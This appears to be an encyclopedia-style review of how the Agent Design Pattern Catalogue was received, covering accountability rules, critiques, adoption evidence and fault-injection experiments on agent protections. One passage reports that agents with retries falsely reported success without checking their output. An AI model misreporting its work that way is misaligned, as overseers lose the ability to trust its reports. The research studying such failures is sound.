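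Milosevic and Rabhi give the example of a system that matches patients with clinical trials. An AI agent has a permit to assess whether a patient is eligible and a burden to explain its assessment. A physician has the burden of deciding whether to enrol the patient, and an embargo prohibits every AI agent from making that decision. Each action must also be traceable through a chain of permits to an identifiable person or organisation. Milosevic and Rabhi write these rules as logical formulas so that software can check them while the system runs.

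Under similar rules, the clinic's five agents could vote on whether the scan looked like a duplicate, but an embargo would prohibit them from cancelling it, so a member of staff would have to decide. The clinic would settle in advance what agents may not do and who must answer for the decision, which a job title such as "planner" or "worker" does not establish. A newly created agent would also need a permit that someone could trace to its source.

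Milosevic and Rabhi present the trial-matching system as a worked design and give no measurements of its performance. The rules also work only if people prohibit the right actions. A clinic that regarded duplicate bookings as routine might have let the agents cancel the scan. If the clinic did require approval, the staff member who gave it could become a convenient person to blame. Someone who approves 200 cancellations a day on the agents' advice may well miss the one that matters, as many of Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands. The system would still record that she had met her obligation.

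## How researchers and agent builders received it, 2025 to 2026

Most of the response to the *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* has come from researchers, who cite it, criticise it and propose their own schemes. The authors' group has applied some of the patterns in its own projects. There is little evidence that other teams have used the catalogue to build agents.

### Use by the authors' own group

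The authors describe using the patterns in a project to build a platform for custom agents. One product, Universal Task Assistant, helps people learn to use mobile apps. Its proactive goal creator captures the phone's screen, identifies the buttons and other elements on it, and acts for the user. Another, Prompt Sapper, is a development environment for services that link several calls to an AI model. Its assistant asks users what they need (a passive goal creator), refines their task descriptions and drafts the outline of the service (a prompt/response optimiser), and keeps the available components in a tool/agent registry.

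In related work, Shamsujjoha and colleagues classified and compared options for guardrails, such as what a guardrail inspects and what action it takes. Xia and colleagues divided the evaluation of AI systems into tests of the whole system and tests of its components.

The two products used four of the 18 patterns, and the classifications developed two more. The examples include none of the planning, reflection or cooperation patterns, although the authors' main claims about reliability and accountability depend on them. The authors report no measurements, such as whether people finished tasks faster when Universal Task Assistant could see the screen. They don't say whether the developers chose these designs from a list or the authors recognised them afterwards.

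The group later worked on how an architect can tell whether a chosen design is good enough, a question the catalogue leaves open. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts ATAM, an established method in which architects test a design against concrete scenarios. The paper's nine authors include Xu and Rick Kazman, who helped create ATAM. Evaluators start with the agent's goals and the regulations that apply to it. They then write and rank scenarios, look for weaknesses in the design, and repeat the exercise as the agent changes.

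To help with this, Lu and colleagues provide 11 general scenarios, each for a different quality, such as accuracy, privacy or contestability. They tried the method on Luna, an assistant that answers tax professionals' questions using Australian legislation and Tax Office rulings. In one scenario, a professional disputes Luna's advice on retirement savings, and the target is for tax experts to resolve every such case within 48 hours, which is closer to redress than anything in the 18 patterns.

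Luna had stored each web page of rulings as a single searchable item, so irrelevant material on a page could make the right answer harder to find. Because of the evaluation, the new design stores each question separately. It also reuses earlier answers to similar questions, after checking that the law hasn't changed. The team considered generating several versions of each prompt but decided that the extra model calls would cost too much.

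Lu and colleagues set a target of 95% accuracy but don't report Luna's accuracy before or after the changes, and two of them work for the company that makes Luna. The case is evidence that the method can produce a useful list of improvements, but not that Luna became more accurate. It also isn't evidence that the group used the catalogue, because *AgentArcEval* cites the 2023 reference architecture but not the catalogue.

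### Criticism from other researchers

Some researchers cite the catalogue only in passing. Souza and Machado (2026) do so in *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* when they argue that engineers should assess an agent's behaviour with metrics rather than isolated tests of its components. The citation fits this argument only loosely, because the catalogue's agent evaluator does test components separately. Souza and Machado are concerned with diagnosing failures. If an agent books the wrong hotel, an engineer can't tell from an overall success rate whether the planner, the memory or the choice of tool was at fault.

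In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) call the catalogue and the 2023 architecture "valuable inventories", but object that Xu and colleagues collected features of existing agents without a theory of why the parts interact as they do. They also compare the catalogue with *Design Patterns*, a 1994 book that is still the standard model for programmers and whose patterns specify how parts of a program should work together. In their view, choosing between a single-path and a multi-path planner is a high-level decision that leaves this structure undefined.

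They are right that the catalogue has no unifying theory. The objection about interactions is only partly fair, because each pattern has a "related patterns" entry, and some of these entries describe how patterns work together. For example, the registry lists the available tools, and the agent adapter converts the chosen tool's interface into a form the agent can use. The adapter shares its name and purpose with a pattern from the 1994 book. Other entries are too general to help. According to its entry, retrieval-augmented generation can complement all the other patterns, which doesn't help an architect decide where to use it first.

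Dao and colleagues propose dividing an agent into five subsystems, for reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication, with 12 patterns to connect them. One pattern, the Integrator, checks incoming information before the agent relies on it. They apply the scheme to ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and point out that ReAct has no way to validate what it observes or to learn from failures over time. The criticism is reasonable, but they concede that the framework is mainly conceptual and that they have not yet measured whether the patterns improve an agent. A theory like this would be more useful to an architect if it predicted failures that a list of existing designs would miss.

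Huang and Zhou instead criticize the catalogue's "flat category system". They classify patterns both by what the agent is doing, such as remembering or reflecting, and by how the work flows, such as in a chain or a loop. They argue that without both, architects can't distinguish designs that have the same structure but different purposes. For example, a central agent that directs several others might be dividing up a task, asking for specialist advice or monitoring the others for faults.

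The catalogue does lack these two dimensions, but its decision model groups the patterns by design problem, so it is more than a flat list. It also distinguishes designs with similar structures. In both cross-reflection and role-based cooperation, one agent sends work to another and gets a result back, but cross-reflection is for checking a plan and role-based cooperation is for dividing labour.

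An architect can't easily find all the designs in the catalogue that involve a loop. This matters because loops share the risk of never ending, and none of the 18 patterns is about when to stop. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that problems with ending tasks made up 25.6% of the difficulties developers discussed. Sorting the patterns by structure would make this gap easier to notice.

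Huang and Zhou also offer rules for choosing patterns, based on constraints such as time and the consequences of failure. They drew up designs for four settings, including a hospital that has 60 seconds to assess each patient and a law firm that has eight hours to review 500 contracts. One rule they infer is that shorter deadlines require simpler designs, so the first fix for a slow prototype is to remove a pattern. The advice is sensible, but they call the rule an "empirical law" based on designs they made themselves. Their design for handling network alerts within five minutes also uses nine patterns, although the rule allows five to seven when the deadline is a matter of minutes.

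Their classification, which began with 28 patterns, has also needed revision. In September 2026 the pattern for monitoring agents was removed from the grid because it applied to too many activities to fit in one cell. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) explains this change and sets out four conditions for keeping a pattern. One is that teams who don't know the pattern run into a specific, reproducible failure. The Data61 catalogue would probably be shorter under this rule. It describes one-shot model querying, for instance, as the default way to use a model, so it is hard to see how a team could fail by not knowing about it.

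Both groups of critics were presenting alternatives, so they had a reason to emphasise the catalogue's gaps. In 2026 an architect could choose among four schemes, including Milosevic and Rabhi's patterns with formal roles. The schemes had 12, 18, 28 and 46 patterns, and nobody had compared how well engineers design agents with each.

### Whether agent builders use it

Guides from AI companies include many designs similar to those in the catalogue. Google Cloud describes a "review and critique" pattern in which one agent produces a draft and another checks it against set criteria, much like the catalogue's cross-reflection. Its coordinator pattern resembles role-based cooperation, and its swarm pattern, in which agents critique and build on each other's proposals, resembles debate. Google Cloud doesn't mention the catalogue in its descriptions of these three patterns. Anthropic's *Building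 Effective Agents*, from December 2024, describes a pattern similar to review and critique, called evaluator-optimizer.

These companies could have learned from the same earlier systems the catalogue drew on, or thought of the designs themselves, so the similarity is not evidence that they adopted the catalogue's patterns. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, was already promoting reflection, tool use, planning and multi-agent collaboration in March 2024, two months before the catalogue's preprint.

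In *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, Dai (2026) shows how to separate these explanations by reading the code and revision histories of three open-source harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that makes it work as an agent. The developers had started with opposing philosophies, but their harnesses came to share five features, such as small or outsourced control loops and session records that the software can replay. Dai attributes this to a mixture of parallel discovery, the spread of ideas and direct reuse. In the clearest case of reuse, DeepSeek's harness depends on a software package from the developers of another harness, Pi.

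The code shows a dependency like that, but not where a developer got a pattern. If a program has one agent check another's work, the developer may have taken the idea from the catalogue, Google Cloud or a colleague, or may have had no particular source for it.

Adoption of less common ideas, such as recording agents' votes on a blockchain, would be better evidence of influence. Dai found that none of the three harnesses kept a record that an outsider could check for tampering. This finding doesn't suggest that the group's most distinctive advice has spread, but it covers only three programming tools, which may not need votes.

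Many developers probably encounter these designs as features of frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents from ready-made parts. Wang and colleagues examined 1,575 agent projects and 8,710 developer discussions, and identified ten widely used frameworks. More than 80% of developers reported difficulty finding the framework that best met their needs, and many projects combined several. At least six of the ten, including LangChain and CrewAI, appear in the catalogue as known uses. The catalogue clearly draws on these frameworks, but it is much less clear that their developers learned anything from it.

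Dao and colleagues, Huang and Zhou, and Souza and Machado all cite the catalogue, but none of them used it to design an agent, so citations alone are weak evidence of use. Better evidence would be an outside team's account of a decision it made with the catalogue, including which patterns the team compared and how the chosen one performed.

### A search for patterns in code

In *A Methodology for Investigating AI Patterns Prevalence in Software Repositories* (2026), Perera, Piyumal and colleagues looked for AI patterns directly in software. They used a language model to extract 769 candidate patterns from 44 sources, then grouped these into 78 and then into 14 broad classes. They mention a work on agent design patterns by "Liu et al.", which is probably the catalogue, but their reference list has no such entry.

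They then collected 100 open-source AI projects, avoiding the most popular ones because those were mostly foundational tools rather than applications. They divided the code into 2,442 groups of closely connected functions and trained a classifier to recognise the classes. Several classes had too few examples, so the final version distinguished only seven classes and "None". It was right 56% of the time, compared with about 24% for always answering "None" on the same examples. It recognised only 30% of the examples of "Agent Architecture", the class most relevant here, which included debates and other arrangements of several agents.

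Perera and colleagues tried to correct for such errors when they estimated how common each class was. The classifier recognises 30% of the real cases of agent architecture. Suppose it labels 3.4% of the code as agent architecture and wrongly applies that label to 2% of everything else. If *t* is the true share, then 0.30*t* + 0.02(1 − *t*) = 0.034, which makes *t* 5%. If the rate of false labels is 3% instead, *t* falls to about 1.5%. A small mistake about the error rates can change the estimate greatly. The researchers' margins of error allow for chance variation in the counts but not for uncertainty in the error rates, which for agent architecture come from just 20 examples.

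Even a perfect classifier wouldn't measure use of the catalogue, because it would find designs without showing where developers learned them. The classes are also too broad. "Agent Architecture" doesn't separate voting from debate, and the class for planning and reasoning had so few examples that it was merged into "None". With a better classifier, the study's method could show which kinds of design are common, which would be a useful check on the catalogue's known uses.

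### How to test whether patterns help

A common design isn't necessarily beneficial, so Huang and colleagues tested for benefit by building three small systems, planting faults in them, and switching two kinds of protection on and off. One kind checked that the system had the right information or result. The other controlled execution, including the order of steps, retries and recovery after a crash. They tested each system on 12 types of scenario, with ten variations of each. Some scenarios required the system to refuse or stop safely, such as when a user wasn't authorised to change a record.

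| Protection | Updating business records | Sharing files | Publishing maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 completed | 2 completed | 1 completed |
| Checks only | 4 completed, 2 safely refused | 2 completed, 4 safely refused | 1 completed, 3 safely stopped |
| Execution controls only | 6 completed | 7 completed | 2 completed |
| Both | 9 completed, 2 safely refused | 7 completed, 4 safely refused | 8 completed, 3 safely stopped |

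With both protections, each system handled 11 of the 12 types correctly, compared with 2, 2 and 1 with neither. The business system shows why both were needed. If it crashed just after adding an amount to a record, it could add the amount again when it restarted. Execution controls prevented this by saving the change together with a note that the step was complete. But they couldn't detect when the record was the wrong one, so a system with only these controls could still add the amount to the wrong record, though only once.

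The benefit of combining protections varied. In the map scenarios, the system with only checks completed no more than the basic system, the one with only execution controls completed one more, and the one with both completed seven more. The combination helped because a system can't repair a blank map until it detects that the map is blank. In the shared-file scenarios, the combination completed no more than execution controls alone, but it produced four more safe refusals.

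Adding retries to an agent can make it falsely report success more often. The basic map system did so in 8 of the 12 scenario types, and with execution controls alone this rose to 10. Retrying got the system past some early errors, after which it reported success without looking at the map. Even when nothing went wrong, protection increased the number of operations from two to five for business records, six to twelve for files and one to three for maps.

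These numbers don't predict success rates in real use, because the researchers chose faults that the protections were supposed to handle. All three combined systems still failed when the information they relied on was wrong. A program, rather than a language model, generated the same proposed actions each time, which made the systems easier to compare but left out much of the unpredictability of real agents. The protections were mostly established techniques, such as validation and database transactions, and the experiment did not test the Data61 catalogue's 18 patterns.

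Researchers could test those patterns in a similar way. They could plant errors in a set of trips and run an AI travel agent on that set with cross-reflection, with human reflection, with both and with neither. The results would show which errors each kind of review catches, what it costs, and whether a second kind adds anything.

They would need to choose the scoring carefully. Huang and colleagues also re-examined an earlier trial in which language models extracted legal obligations from a document. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one design scored 0.64 and a simpler one scored 0.43. The original scoring gave credit for matching the right section of the source, which favoured the first design because it was built to preserve section references. When the researchers removed that credit, the first design's score fell to 0.29 and the simpler one's stayed at 0.43.

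Evidence that a pattern works would not show whether a catalogue helps engineers choose patterns well. There is some precedent for testing this kind of question with people. In 2001 Prechelt and colleagues had professional programmers maintain software built with either traditional design patterns or simpler alternatives. The patterns helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Huang and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a trial in which three groups of engineers would build agents. One group would get a conventional checklist, another a flat catalogue of patterns, and the third the same patterns arranged by Huang and Zhou's two dimensions, with a procedure for choosing among them. Everyone would have the same time and budget, and the main measure would be how many requirements their finished systems met. The researchers plan to compare the two arrangements of patterns, but comparing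 the flat catalogue with the checklist would better show how useful a catalogue like Data61's is. They suggest starting with about 24 engineers, eight in each group, which would help them plan a larger trial but would probably be too few to detect a modest benefit.
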